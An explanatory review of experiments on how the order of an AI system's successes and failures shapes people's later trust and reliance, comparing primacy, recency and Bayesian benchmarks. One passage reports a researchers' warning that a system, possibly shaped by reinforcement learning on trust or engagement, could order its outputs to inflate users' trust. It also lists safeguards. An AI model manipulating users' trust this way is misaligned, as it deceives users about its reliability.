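# How early AI successes and failures shape later reliance on AI

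## What an order effect is and how it is measured

An order effect is a difference in how people treat an AI system's answers caused by the order in which they saw its successes and failures. Suppose two people each work through the same 20 answers from an AI system, 14 right and 6 wrong. One sees the 6 wrong answers first (a weak-first order), and the other sees the 14 right answers first (a strong-first order). By the end, both have seen the system be right 70% of the time. If people given the weak-first order later use the system more or less than people given the strong-first order, and the two groups don't otherwise differ, the order caused the difference.

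Psychologists studied order effects long before they ran experiments with AI. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) cites older work on memory, belief updating and voting. With AI, order effects are partly a practical concern. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) notes that the designers of a tool that people explore freely have little control over when a user runs into its mistakes.

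### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliance is what a user does with AI output, such as accepting it, following it or betting on it. Trust is how dependable the user believes or reports the AI to be. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by people's choices. The two often move together, but they can differ. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) mention people who have a low opinion of a system but have to rely on it anyway.

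Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right. In the 20-answer case, where the AI is right 14 times, a user who accepts everything over-relies six times, and a user who rejects everything under-relies 14 times. Neither user has distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although the first user's 14 correct answers may look respectable. This is why Raees and Papangelis criticize studies that measure only how often people agree with the AI.

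Many systems also show a confidence score, which estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Confidence is calibrated when the scores match accuracy, so that answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Calibrated reliance means relying on the AI when it is likely to do better than the user alone, and not otherwise. If the scores are calibrated, someone who gets 65% of the questions right unaided should take an answer marked 80% and ignore one marked 55%. About one in five of the answers marked 80% will still be wrong, and accepting a wrong answer counts as over-reliance when an experiment scores each answer separately. Participants who follow a sound policy will therefore still show some over-reliance.

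### Primacy, recency and anchoring

A primacy effect occurs when evidence has more weight in the final judgement if it comes early than if it comes late. A recency effect is the opposite. Both terms describe a result without specifying its cause.

Anchoring is closer to a cause of order effects. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, used the word for starting an estimate from an initial value and adjusting it too little. In their best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel landed on 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel landed on 65. The number held no information about the percentage, so the difference did not come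 from giving some evidence too much weight.

In a second demonstration, which is closer to an order effect, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw the numbers in rising order and 2,250 among those who saw them in falling order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people multiply the first few numbers and then extrapolate too little from the result. An early run of good AI answers could act as an anchor in the same way, producing a primacy effect. But a user who stopped paying attention after the first few answers would also show primacy, even without an anchor.

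The AI literature uses these terms more loosely. Nourani and colleagues treat "anchoring bias", "order bias" and "first impressions" as other names used in research on the primacy effect. In an earlier experiment, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), Nourani, King and Ragan used "first impressions" for the order of right and wrong model outputs. They applied the term to all participants, including those without expertise in the subject, whose trust later followed what they observed. "First impression" can therefore refer to primacy, to an anchor, or to an experiment in which later evidence outweighed earlier evidence. The label is a poorer guide to a study than what the researchers varied and when they took their measurements.

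### Order within a single decision

The phrase also appears in research on a different problem. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Amazon shows before its customer reviews. The 278 participants rated each of four products (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags) on five-point scales three times: after the product description, after one further source, and after a second. Some participants saw the AI summary and then four customer reviews, while others saw the reviews first. The researchers rewrote each real Amazon summary into a favourable and an unfavourable version covering the same features, and paired these with good or bad reviews.

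In the regression model, the summary shifted attitudes towards its own verdict by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, participants leaned towards the reviews. They also underrated the summary, ranking it as more helpful than the reviews in under 16% of cases, although it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27 to 28%.

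Wang and colleagues call this anchoring on whichever source comes first. Their results only partly fit that description, because anchoring should also have weakened the influence of reviews when they came second, and it did not. A simpler explanation is that people gave little weight to a summary once they had read some reviews themselves.

Participants in this experiment judged each product afresh, and nobody told them whether a summary was accurate. The experiment tests the effect of order within one decision, which is whether a person sees the AI's view before or after forming their own. The two people with 20 answers, by contrast, learn whether each answer was right or wrong, and each outcome is evidence about the next answer. A person might be prone to only one of these order effects, so a result about where to put a summary on a page does not show how a bad first week affects later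 use.

### What an ideal learner would conclude

To call an order effect a bias, one must know what a reasonable person would conclude from the same evidence. The usual benchmark is a Bayesian learner, who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Suppose the user assumes that the AI has a fixed but unknown accuracy, θ, and that each answer is right with probability θ regardless of earlier answers. Suppose the user also starts from a Beta(2,2) distribution over θ, as if they had already seen two right answers and two wrong ones. The mean of this distribution is 2/(2+2), or 0.50. Each right answer adds one to the first parameter of the Beta distribution and each wrong answer adds one to the second, so fourteen right and six wrong answers give Beta(16,8), with a mean of 16/24, or 0.67.

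The order of the answers does not affect the final belief because any sequence of 14 right and 6 wrong answers has the same probability, θ¹⁴(1−θ)⁶. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) calls this property path independence. A user whose starting belief contains more imaginary answers, or "pseudocounts", changes that belief less in response to the same evidence. Someone who began at Beta(20,20) would end at 34/60, or 0.57, after the same 20 answers in any order, so being stubborn does not by itself make a person prone to order effects.

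On the way to that shared endpoint, however, the two users' beliefs are far apart.

| Answers seen so far | Expected accuracy, weak-first | Expected accuracy, strong-first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Suppose the strong-first and weak-first users would each get 60% of the questions right alone, and both learn the correct answer after every question. The strong-first user has reason to rely on the AI from its second right answer onwards, even during the six errors at the end. The weak-first user has no reason to rely on it until after 17 answers. Their total reliance over the session will therefore differ greatly, even though neither has made a mistake in judging when to rely on the AI.

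This all assumes that the AI's accuracy is fixed, but it can change when developers replace models or users move on to harder tasks. When the AI may be changing, recent answers predict the next one better than old answers do, so an ideal learner should weight them more heavily. In the extreme case, both users learn that the developer swapped the model after the tenth answer, and they start again from Beta(2,2). The weak-first user has seen the new model give ten right answers and should expect an accuracy of 0.86. The strong-first user has seen it give four right answers and six wrong ones and should expect 0.43. A recency effect is an error only if people had grounds to think the system was stable, and participants in an experiment with a scripted AI may have no way of knowing whether it was.

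### Reversing the order

In the basic experiment, researchers show the same cases in different orders to separate groups and compare the groups. The groups have to be separate because someone who has seen the cases in one order is no longer new to the system.

Pesenti and colleagues tested for an order effect with 359 people. Each participant saw 40 blurred photographs with a box that a fictitious model had supposedly drawn around a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to a better place. In every group, 60% of the boxes were correct over the whole session. The weak-first group saw 40% correct in the first half and 80% in the second, the strong-first group saw the reverse, and a third group saw 60% throughout. The third group provides a baseline for working out whether a difference between the other two comes from the weak start, the strong start or both.

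Nourani and colleagues gave up some of this control for realism. Participants checked whether kitchen staff were following a list of policies, using a working model that searched cooking videos for particular activities. The model handled some policies well and others poorly, and the researchers varied which kind came early. But participants wrote their own queries, so two people in the same group could see different outputs. Scripted accuracy avoids that problem, and Biswas and colleagues chose it because the accuracy of real systems fluctuates too much to compare with a Bayesian benchmark. Experiments with scripted accuracy show how people learn from a series of correct and incorrect outputs, but they show little about any particular AI product.

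### Choosing what to measure

Some researchers measure how much trust or reliance drops right after an error. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 participants evaluate 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice, and found that trust fell after both early and late errors. In *When Algorithms Err*, Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023) compared reliance after a substantial error when people had just begun using an algorithm with reliance after a much later one, and found that the timing affected reliance.

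Such a measure shows the effect of one mistake at that moment. It is hard to use as evidence of bias, because the ideal learner's drops in belief also vary in size. After answer number *t*, the ideal change in belief is (*f* − *m*)/(*n* + *t*), where *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *m* is the belief just before the answer, and *n* is the number of pseudocounts at the start. With Beta(2,2), *n* is 4. A wrong first answer lowers the expected accuracy by 0.10, from 0.50 to 0.40. A wrong fifteenth answer, after fourteen right ones, lowers it by about 0.05, from 0.89 to 0.84. Even for a user with no bias, then, the early error lowers belief about twice as much. The size of a drop can also depend on the previous failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of people working with a robot that fails, trust fell more sharply when a failure followed a mild one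 than when it followed a severe one.

Biswas and colleagues found a way to correct for the ideal learner's unequal steps. They asked 240 participants in advance what they would believe about the AI after one more right or wrong answer. They used the replies to work out how far each person's belief should move after every outcome, then compared this with the belief the person reported. People's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, a pattern known as conservative updating.

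Researchers can also ask for an overall judgement after the sequence ends. The benchmark applies most directly here, since both users in the 20-answer case should say 0.67, and a gap between groups would suggest primacy or recency. Pesenti and colleagues gave participants a short questionnaire on the model's accuracy and trustworthiness. The average scores on its seven-point scale were nearly identical, at 3.06 for the weak-first group and 3.13 for the strong-first group. However, a questionnaire measures trust rather than reliance, and people fill it in while the last few cases are still fresh in their minds.

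Average behaviour over the whole session cannot replace that final judgement. On difficult photographs with a misplaced box, the weak-first group in the same experiment had a slightly lower average overlap with the model's box than the strong-first group (0.19 against 0.24). Pesenti and colleagues suggest a small primacy effect. But the weak-first participants met most of the misplaced boxes early, during the model's bad stretch, while the strong-first participants met most of theirs late, after a good run. Ideal learners would have differed in the same direction, so the result does not establish that participants gave early evidence too much weight.

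After the groups have gone through their different orders, researchers can give everyone the same final block of cases and compare reliance there. Because these cases are identical, any difference between the groups must come from what happened earlier. To isolate the effect of order, the groups must also have seen the same earlier cases, in opposite orders. Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment, with 354 participants, did not meet this condition. Everyone had an identical second session, but in the first session the model had been right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The groups had therefore seen different amounts of good and bad evidence, and the researchers had also told them that the model had just been updated. The experiment tests the effect of a good or bad start across an announced update, which is broader than an order effect. In a shared final block, the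 first few cases reveal most about the effect of the earlier order, and the later cases show whether that effect lasts as people gain new experience.

What researchers report can depend on what they measure. Suppose the strong-first users abruptly lose faith in the system when errors begin at answer 15, and rate it lower than the weak-first users do after answer 20. Both groups then see the same block of answers, and after five good ones they use the system in the same way. A researcher who measured the drop would report a strong reaction to late errors, one who asked for a rating after answer 20 would report a recency effect, and one who measured only use after the first five answers of the shared block would report no order effect.

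## The view that early experience sets lasting reliance

On this view, people form an impression of an AI system from its first few answers and interpret its later answers through that impression. They see a mistake as an exception if the system started well, and a right answer as luck if it started badly. Their reliance therefore stays closer to what the early answers would justify than to what the whole record would.

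Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, describe people who make early assumptions about something and stay anchored to them. They link this to confirmation bias, in which people collect more evidence for what they already think and neglect evidence that could refute it. Nourani and colleagues' 2021 paper also draws on a survey of critical-care decision-making by Lighthall and Vazquez-Guillamet, who point to a tendency to stand by a decision already made instead of starting again.

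These processes would work differently. Someone who discounts the AI's later successes sees them but gives them too little weight. Someone with confirmation bias may see few of them, because they open only the answers they expect to be wrong. A person who decided in the first ten minutes to check everything by hand may carry on out of habit, whatever they now think of the system. Seeing more good answers might change the mind of someone who had looked only for bad ones, but it would do little to change a habit.

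Early answers also have a large effect on an unbiased learner, who has little else to go on at first. The view therefore has to claim that the effect lasts longer than it would for such a learner. In the 20-answer example, the weak-first user should still be below the unbiased figure of 0.67 at the end and the strong-first user above it, and their reliance should still differ in a shared final block.

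Researchers differ in how firmly they hold the view. Nourani and colleagues warn that biases from first impressions "can have lasting effects on users' minds". The University of Zurich's *Patricia Kahr receives her Doctorate!*, which summarises Kahr's thesis on trust and reliance over repeated use, states more cautiously that early experiences "may anchor behavior".

### The kitchen-policy experiment

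Nourani and colleagues tested the idea in their experiment on kitchen policies. A tutorial video introduced a fictional restaurant owner who wanted to know whether her staff had followed the kitchen rules over the past week. The footage included 30 videos, six for each of five days, each showing one cook preparing one food. Participants chose an action, an object and a location from menus, and the tool sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. One part of the tool's model labelled the contents of each frame, and another corrected those labels, partly by using patterns it had learned in the order of cooking activities.

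The researchers wrote four policies around things the model detected badly, such as pineapples, and four around things it detected well, such as carrots. One policy was "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards", and another limited pineapples to three days a week. A participant who trusted the search results for pineapples could easily miscount the days. Participants could discover the model's mistakes only by watching the videos.

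Strong-first participants had the four policies that suited the model at the top of their list, and weak-first participants had them at the bottom. A ninth policy, about washing hands, was in the middle of every list as an attention check. Participants could take the policies in any order, but people in pilot tests had worked from top to bottom. If some participants did not follow the list order, the two groups' experiences would have been more alike, and the experiment would probably have understated the effect of order.

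The researchers also varied, independently of order, whether the tool explained its results. Participants who received explanations could see which segments of a video the model had used, the three activities it ranked most likely in each segment, and bars showing its confidence in each item it had detected. The others could only watch the video.

The participants were 116 university students, who took about 20 minutes to check the policies. Six failed the attention check, which left 57 people in the strong-first order and 53 in the weak-first order. About half of each group received explanations. Afterwards, participants estimated how accurately the model detected particular items, such as carrots, and said whether they were confident in each estimate. They also predicted whether the model would match each of 12 still frames to a given search.

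Order made a statistically significant difference to five measures.

| Measure | Difference between the orders | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about the policies | More in the strong-first group | F(1,106) = 6.55 |
| Estimated accuracy on items the model detected well | Lower in the weak-first group | F(1,106) = 6.24 |
| Confidence in those estimates | Lower in the weak-first group | F(1,106) = 3.94 |
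| Reported use of explanations | Lower in the weak-first group | F(1,156) = 4.76 |
| Confidence in predictions about frames | Lower in the weak-first group, but only without explanations | F(1,106) = 5.20, for the interaction |

The F statistic compares variation between groups with variation within them. In an experiment of this size, an F above about 3.93 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the result for confidence in the estimates is only just significant. The differences in policy errors and in estimated accuracy are each about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

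Weak-first participants got more of the policies right than strong-first participants, but they underestimated the model's accuracy on items it detected well, such as carrots. Strong-first participants judged those strengths more accurately. The two groups' estimates for badly detected items, such as pineapples, did not differ significantly.

Nourani and colleagues say that strong-first participants built a more accurate mental model, or set of beliefs about what the AI does well and badly, but only their estimates for the AI's strengths were more accurate. When participants had to predict what the AI would do with a particular frame, order made no significant difference, and they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

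Strong-first participants made more errors whether or not they saw explanations, and explanations had no significant influence on policy errors or on the estimates. With 26 to 29 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction in the order effect. Explanations narrowed the gap in confidence about predictions by making weak-first participants more confident, but they did not make anyone more accurate.

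### Why strong-first participants made more errors

Nourani and colleagues attribute the extra errors to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. In their account, a good start led strong-first participants to rely too much on the tool, and a bad start led weak-first participants to rely on themselves. The researchers inferred over-reliance from the errors and from participants' reports of how much they had used the explanations, but did not measure how often people accepted a wrong search result.

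These reports only weakly support the view. Someone who opens an explanation may be trusting the model or checking it, so heavier use could mean more scrutiny. The paper's discussion adds that strong-first participants found the explanations more helpful, but its results show an order effect only for use. Order did not significantly affect how many searches people ran for each policy or how long they spent on the task, and both might have changed if one group had been checking much less.

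The analysis also treated the ratings as independent when they probably weren't. Each of the 54 people with explanations rated three types of explanation, and the 162 ratings were analyzed as if they had come from 162 people. Someone who used one type heavily probably used the others heavily too, so the ratings contain less independent information than the test assumed. If each person's ratings correlated at even 0.1, the effect of order on use would fall just short of significance.

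Even if strong-first participants relied on the tool more when they reached the pineapples, that would not show that they gave early evidence too much weight. They encountered its failures after a run of successes, while the weak-first group encountered them with no prior experience of it, so unbiased learners would also have made more errors in the strong-first order.

Tiredness could have had the same effect. Policies that expose the model's weaknesses are also harder to check, because participants have to watch more video to make up for its mistakes. Strong-first participants checked these policies in the second half of the session. If people become less careful as they go on, they will make more errors when the hard policies come last, even if their opinion of the AI has not changed. Breaking down the errors by type of policy would not distinguish tiredness from over-reliance, because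 both would concentrate the extra errors on the late, hard policies. A comparison group that checked the same policies in the same two orders without an AI system would be a better test.

### Evidence against a recency effect

The accuracy estimates are better evidence for the view than the policy errors, because participants made them after completing all the policies. Weak-first participants had just finished the four policies that suited the model, yet they rated its strengths lower than the strong-first group did. If the latest cases had counted most, they should have rated those strengths higher. An unbiased learner would have given the same ratings in either order, so the difference is in the direction of primacy.

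One difficulty is that the two groups may not have seen the same evidence, since participants chose their own searches and videos. A person who had learned to distrust the tool on pineapples may have watched fewer of its correct matches for carrots, or looked harder for carrots it had missed. The early errors would then have had a lasting effect within the session by changing what the person saw, even if the person weighed that evidence without bias. The average number of searches did not differ between the groups, but people can form quite different impressions of the results from the same number of searches.

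The researchers' standard of accuracy may also have made weak-first participants look more mistaken than they were. For each item, the researchers defined the model's true accuracy as the share of its reported matches that were correct, which leaves out videos it should have matched but did not. Participants who noticed these omissions and lowered their estimates would count as underestimating the model. The choice of standard affects which group was closer to the truth, but not the gap between the groups.

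A primacy effect should also have led participants who saw the model's strengths first to overestimate how well it detected pineapples and the other badly detected items. Nourani and colleagues found no significant difference in these estimates. They suspect that many participants missed the model's omissions because the list of non-matching videos was usually longer and took more work to check. If so, the model's early weaknesses were less obvious to participants than the researchers intended.

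Early failures cannot have much effect on later reliance if people don't notice them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments with conversational assistants in which participants adjusted to the quality of an assistant's advice only when they received explicit feedback on the right answers. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong on every previous trial persuaded people as well as one that had always been right. The experiments varied an assistant's overall accuracy rather than the order of its successes and failures, but the view that early experience sets lasting reliance also depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones.

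The kitchen experiment also lacked a baseline group that saw strong and weak policies mixed together, so the differences could come from the good start, the bad start or both. People can prefer their own judgement even without a bad start. Nourani and colleagues describe experiments by Sieck and Arkes in which people predicted jurors' opinions with help from a statistical model. Participants generally went with their gut feelings, even though they had been told that the model was right 77% of the time. The weak-first group's self-reliance might therefore be close to what people do by default.

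The results also need replication because none of them meets a strict correction for multiple tests. The researchers compared the two orders on eleven measures. With that many tests, the correction requires a p-value below 0.005, and the smallest p-value for an overall difference, the one for policy errors, was about 0.012. Still, that many significant results would be unusual if order had no effect. The experiment appears in three publications: an extended abstract in 2020 with some of the findings, the full paper in 2021, and the 2022 article, which adds a conceptual model of how users' backgrounds and past experience affect their use of AI. All three use the same data from 110 students, so they count as one study.

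### Early errors and late errors

The kitchen experiment had no shared final block, so its evidence of a lasting effect is limited to what people believed at the end. Kim, Yang and Zhang tracked behaviour in the two experiments of *When Algorithms Err*. Reliance on a predictive algorithm fell substantially after an early error and stayed down, whereas it fell less after a late error and recovered.

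This is close to what we would expect if the view were right, and it concerns reliance itself, whereas the kitchen experiment had only indirect signs of it. Whether it shows a bias depends on what comparison the word "persistent" refers to. Compared with people who have seen no errors, an unbiased learner also reacts more to an early error than to a late one, and for longer. Suppose such a learner starts from Beta(2,2), as in the 20-answer example, and the system makes only one error. If the first answer is wrong, the learner's expected accuracy is 0.40, which is 0.20 lower than if it had been right. After ten more answers, all right, the learner is still 0.07 below someone who has seen no errors. If the error comes at the fifteenth answer instead, the largest shortfall is only 0.05.

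The result reverses when recovery is measured against the learner's own belief just before the error. The learner needs one right answer to return to the starting belief of 0.50 after the early error, but eight to return to 0.89 after the late one. If people take longer to return to their previous level of reliance after an early error than after a late one, they depart from this unbiased pattern in the way the view describes.

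The clearest test compares people who have seen the same number of answers. After 25 answers, 24 of them right, an unbiased learner expects an accuracy of 0.90 regardless of when the error occurred. If everyone has seen the result of every prediction, and people who saw the error early still rely on the algorithm less at that point than people who saw it late, the early error has had more influence than it should.

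Kim, Yang and Zhang also found that the timing of the error no longer had a significant impact on reliance when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. This is a problem for a strong version of the view, in which an early error fixes people's opinion of an algorithm, because that opinion should still affect their reliance when they have more control.

Part of this may be explained by how people are allowed to use the algorithm, which can turn a small difference in belief into a large difference in reliance. Suppose two people would each be right 60% of the time alone. An early error leads one to think the algorithm is right 58% of the time, while a late error leads the other to think it is right 62% of the time. If they can only accept or reject each prediction, the first will reject every one and the second will accept every one. If they can combine the algorithm's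 predictions with their own, weighting each by how good they think it is, they will behave almost identically.

A defender of the view could reply that people may still think badly of the algorithm after an early error but use it anyway, because having control lets them limit the damage when it goes wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure trust as well as reliance. If the early-error group still reported lower trust when it had more control, the bad impression would have lasted and only its effect on behaviour would have disappeared.

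### A later test with the opposite result for trust

Mesters (2025) measured both in *When the AI is wrong*, a short conference abstract. Participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where they estimated the percentage of orange pixels in an image that stood for a reactive substance in a container. They gave a first estimate, saw a recommendation from a simulated AI assistant, and gave a final estimate. The recommendation was faulty in 10% of trials, either early or late in the session. After exclusions, the sample had 197 people, nearly twice as many as in the kitchen experiment.

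Mesters expected an early error to harm both trust and reliance more than a late one. But people who saw the error early rated the assistant as significantly more trustworthy than people who saw it late, and reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. Mesters measured reliance as weight on advice, which is how far people moved from their first estimate towards the assistant's recommendation.

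The reliance result fits Kim, Yang and Zhang's finding about control. Participants in the chemical plant study could move any distance towards the recommendation rather than having to accept or reject it. If that freedom makes the timing of an error unimportant, an early error should have had little effect on their reliance.

The result for trust is harder to reconcile with the view, because late errors reduced trust more than early ones. Mesters wonders whether most participants failed to notice the errors, which would explain why timing made no difference to reliance. But if nobody had noticed them, timing should not have affected trust either, so at least some participants probably noticed them.

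When people are asked repeatedly how much they trust an AI, an answer that stops changing may mean that their impression has become fixed, but it can have other causes. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed the data in which they had found conservative updating. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, people's stated belief about the AI's accuracy did not change after feedback. Some of those people may have stopped learning, but others may have rounded their answers or left out changes that seemed too small to report.

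The kitchen and chemical plant experiments may have had conflicting results because a long bad start leaves an impression that an isolated error does not, but the blurred-photograph experiment by Pesenti and colleagues counts against this explanation. The kitchen model did badly on half of the main policies, so weak-first participants saw a long run of poor performance, whereas the plant assistant was wrong only occasionally. The weak-first group in the photograph experiment also had a long bad start, yet its final ratings of the model were close to those of the strong-first group.

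The researchers also asked different questions. Mesters and Pesenti and colleagues asked about the system as a whole, while the primacy effect in the kitchen study appeared in estimates about particular items that the model detected well. People might form a fair overall opinion of a system and still be slow to learn what it is good at. Nourani and colleagues also asked participants for the model's overall accuracy, but they do not report a comparison of those answers between the two orders.

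## The view that later experience counts as much or more

On this view, people keep revising their opinion of an AI system as they use it, so trust has time to recover after an error in the first few answers but not after one in the last few. The weaker form of the view holds that early and late answers count equally, so people who see the same right and wrong answers in different orders end up with the same trust and reliance. The stronger form holds that recent answers count for more. In the 20-answer example, both users end up at the unbiased figure of 0.67 under the weaker form. Under the stronger form, the weak-first user, who has just seen 14 right answers in a row, ends up above 0.67 and the strong-first user below it.

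The way memory works is one reason to expect later experience to count more than early experience. When people try to recall a list, they usually remember the last items best, then the first, then those in the middle. Someone forming an overall judgment of an AI system may likewise think of its latest answers first.

Trust responds to the latest result. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), trust generally grew as people saw a system perform accurately. But when they trusted it on a task and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust dropped on the next task. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, and the third answer was wrong. Their trust fell immediately, then recovered, quickly at first and more slowly later. Everyone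 saw the error at the same point, so the experiment cannot show whether a late error would have damaged trust more.

### One false alarm among 14 images

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) varied when a single error appeared in a short session. The 364 participants reviewed 14 images that an AI system had supposedly classified. Some played a military operator looking for security risks, and others a social media moderator protecting teenagers from harmful content. For each image, participants said whether they agreed with the classification and then saw the right answer.

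The system made at most one mistake, a false alarm that flagged something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm came on the first image, on the last, at a random point in between, or never. It was either severe or minor, based on ratings the researchers had collected from 117 people beforehand. Two settings, two levels of severity and four timings made 16 groups of about 23 people. After the last image, participants used a five-point scale to respond to statements such as "I can always rely on" the system for classifying images.

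| Mean trust | Error on first image | Error on last image | Error at random point | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

Across both severity levels, mean trust was 3.11 after an error on the first image and 3.01 after an error on the last. That gap is smaller than the one between the two figures for people who saw no errors, 3.40 and 3.26. A minor error made almost no difference to trust, regardless of its position.

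The case for recency therefore depends on the severe errors, where trust was 0.26 points lower when the error came last. Each of those two means comes from about 45 people, so a gap of that size is close to the usual 5% threshold for significance, even before correcting for the number of comparisons.

Some differences between individual groups remained significant after a strict correction. All were in the military setting and involved the group that saw a severe error last. Its trust was 0.74 to 0.91 points lower than that of military groups that saw a minor error or none. But the significant differences did not include the one that would isolate the effect of order, between seeing a severe error last and seeing one first.

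The results also do not establish that timing matters more in military settings. Compared with the matching no-error group, trust after a severe last-image error was 0.85 points lower in the military setting, which was significant, and 0.55 points lower in the social media setting, which was not. But Freel and colleagues found no significant difference between the settings in the joint effect of timing and severity (p = 0.58).

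Participants' comments fit both views of early experience. One person wrote that the system looked bad after a wrong first answer but then went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Another, who also saw a wrong answer first, wrote that the later successes did not "mean anything" because the system could still make substantial mistakes.

Participants rated their trust only once, at the end, so those who saw the error last didn't see the system recover before they answered. If everyone had reviewed another ten images, the gap might have closed within the first few.

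### Judging a whole session from memory

Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of order more cleanly in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*. They showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a small table. The arm fetched all the parts in two videos, some in two and none in two. The failures were easy to see. Every group saw the same videos, but one group saw the failures first, one in the middle and one last. Participants then played a short memory game before answering a final questionnaire, so that they would have to recall the robot's performance.

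On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.59 when the failures came last, significantly lower than the 3.68 when they came first and the 3.65 when they came in the middle. The other two groups began differently but both ended with a success, and their trust was almost the same. A bad start therefore had no detectable effect on trust, although with about 18 people in each group, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

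After each video, participants had also rated how competently the robot performed in it. These ratings were similar across the three groups, averaging between 3.46 and 3.73. When participants rated its competence over the whole session, the failures-last group averaged 2.18 and the others about 3.5. Luebbers and colleagues conclude that researchers can counteract the recency effect by asking for ratings at regular intervals. But the questions between videos were only about the latest video, so the answers show that the groups judged each performance similarly, not whether order would have affected a running opinion of the robot.

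People who judge from memory do not always give recent events more weight. Luebbers and colleagues describe an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which people watched a frisbee player demonstrate skills in rising or falling order of ability. Viewers gave the early skills more weight when they assessed the player only at the end, but this primacy effect disappeared when they assessed each skill in turn.

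People in the robot experiment only watched, so the experiment did not measure reliance. In Mesters's chemical-plant experiment, late errors lowered trust more than early ones, but reliance did not differ significantly. A late error may lower people's opinion of a system without changing how they use it.

### Ordering outputs to win trust

If people forgive early errors once later answers are good, whoever controls the order of a system's outputs could lead users to trust the system more than it deserves. Freel and colleagues warn that a system might give inaccurate answers or misinformation early in a session and finish with accurate, confident ones. A malicious operator could arrange this deliberately, or a designer could cause it by accident while trying to end each session well. Reinforcement learning could also produce this pattern if the reward depended on users' trust or engagement.

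Their warning signs include outputs that appear out of chronological order, confident summaries at the end of a session, and interfaces that hide past errors. They recommend timestamps and tamper-proof logs. They also suggest that regulators consider these features as well as the area in which a system operates, because a system in a low-risk area could still distort its users' trust.

Luebbers and colleagues propose using order effects on purpose. A robot's planning software could keep risky tasks away from the start and end of a session, or prolong the session after a failure. It could also put likely failures where a user who trusts the robot too much will notice them.

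Freel and colleagues present the danger as a hypothesis and did not test a system that reorders its outputs. Their results give it limited support. After a severe error on the first image followed by 13 right answers, trust was still only 2.98, compared with 3.40 in the matching groups with no error, so the right answers did not clearly erase the effect of the mistake. Freel and colleagues also measured trust, whereas a manipulator would usually want people to accept wrong answers. The best order for a manipulator also depends on which view is right, since good answers should come early if first impressions persist and late if recent experience counts for more.

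### The fall after a failure and the recovery

The size of a fall in trust after a failure does not determine how long it lasts. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) compared the size of the fall after early and late failures. Forty people sat in a driving simulator while an automated car drove them along 33 kilometres of motorway, and they could watch YouTube. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved hard into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. This happened about 4 and 9 kilometres into the drive for half of the participants, and at about 22 and 27 kilometres for the rest. Eight times during the drive, participants rated their current trust in the system on a scale from 1 to 7.

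Trust fell by an average of 30.9% after an early failure and 34.6% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). The researchers compared percentages because trust tends to build during a drive, so it has further to fall later. With 20 drivers in each group, the experiment rules out only a large effect of timing. The results are compatible with a fall anywhere from about 12 percentage points larger after an early failure to about 19 points larger after a late one.

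A late error should lower an unbiased learner's belief less than an early one, so drivers who react equally strongly to both may be giving the late error too much weight. But a swerve into another lane would alarm most people at any point, and these drivers were not new to automated driving. They had already completed a practice drive and two drives of about 15 minutes, one in heavy rain with the car drifting towards the lane markings. The researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system, but the drivers may still have carried over an opinion from one drive to the next.

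These percentages measure the immediate fall in trust, not how long it lasted. Ebinger and colleagues traced the recovery only in the early-failure group. That group's trust was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it eventually recovered fully. Its drivers also watched the road more after the failure, then returned to their earlier habits. The late-failure group had only about three minutes of driving left after its second swerve, too little to establish whether its trust would have recovered as well.

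In the legal-case experiment reported in *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), trust returned quickly after both early and late errors. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. The recovery fits the idea that people keep learning, but the fall in reliance after early errors is the opposite of a recency effect. Kim, Yang and Zhang also found that early errors reduce reliance more than late ones, though in their experiments reliance stayed down.

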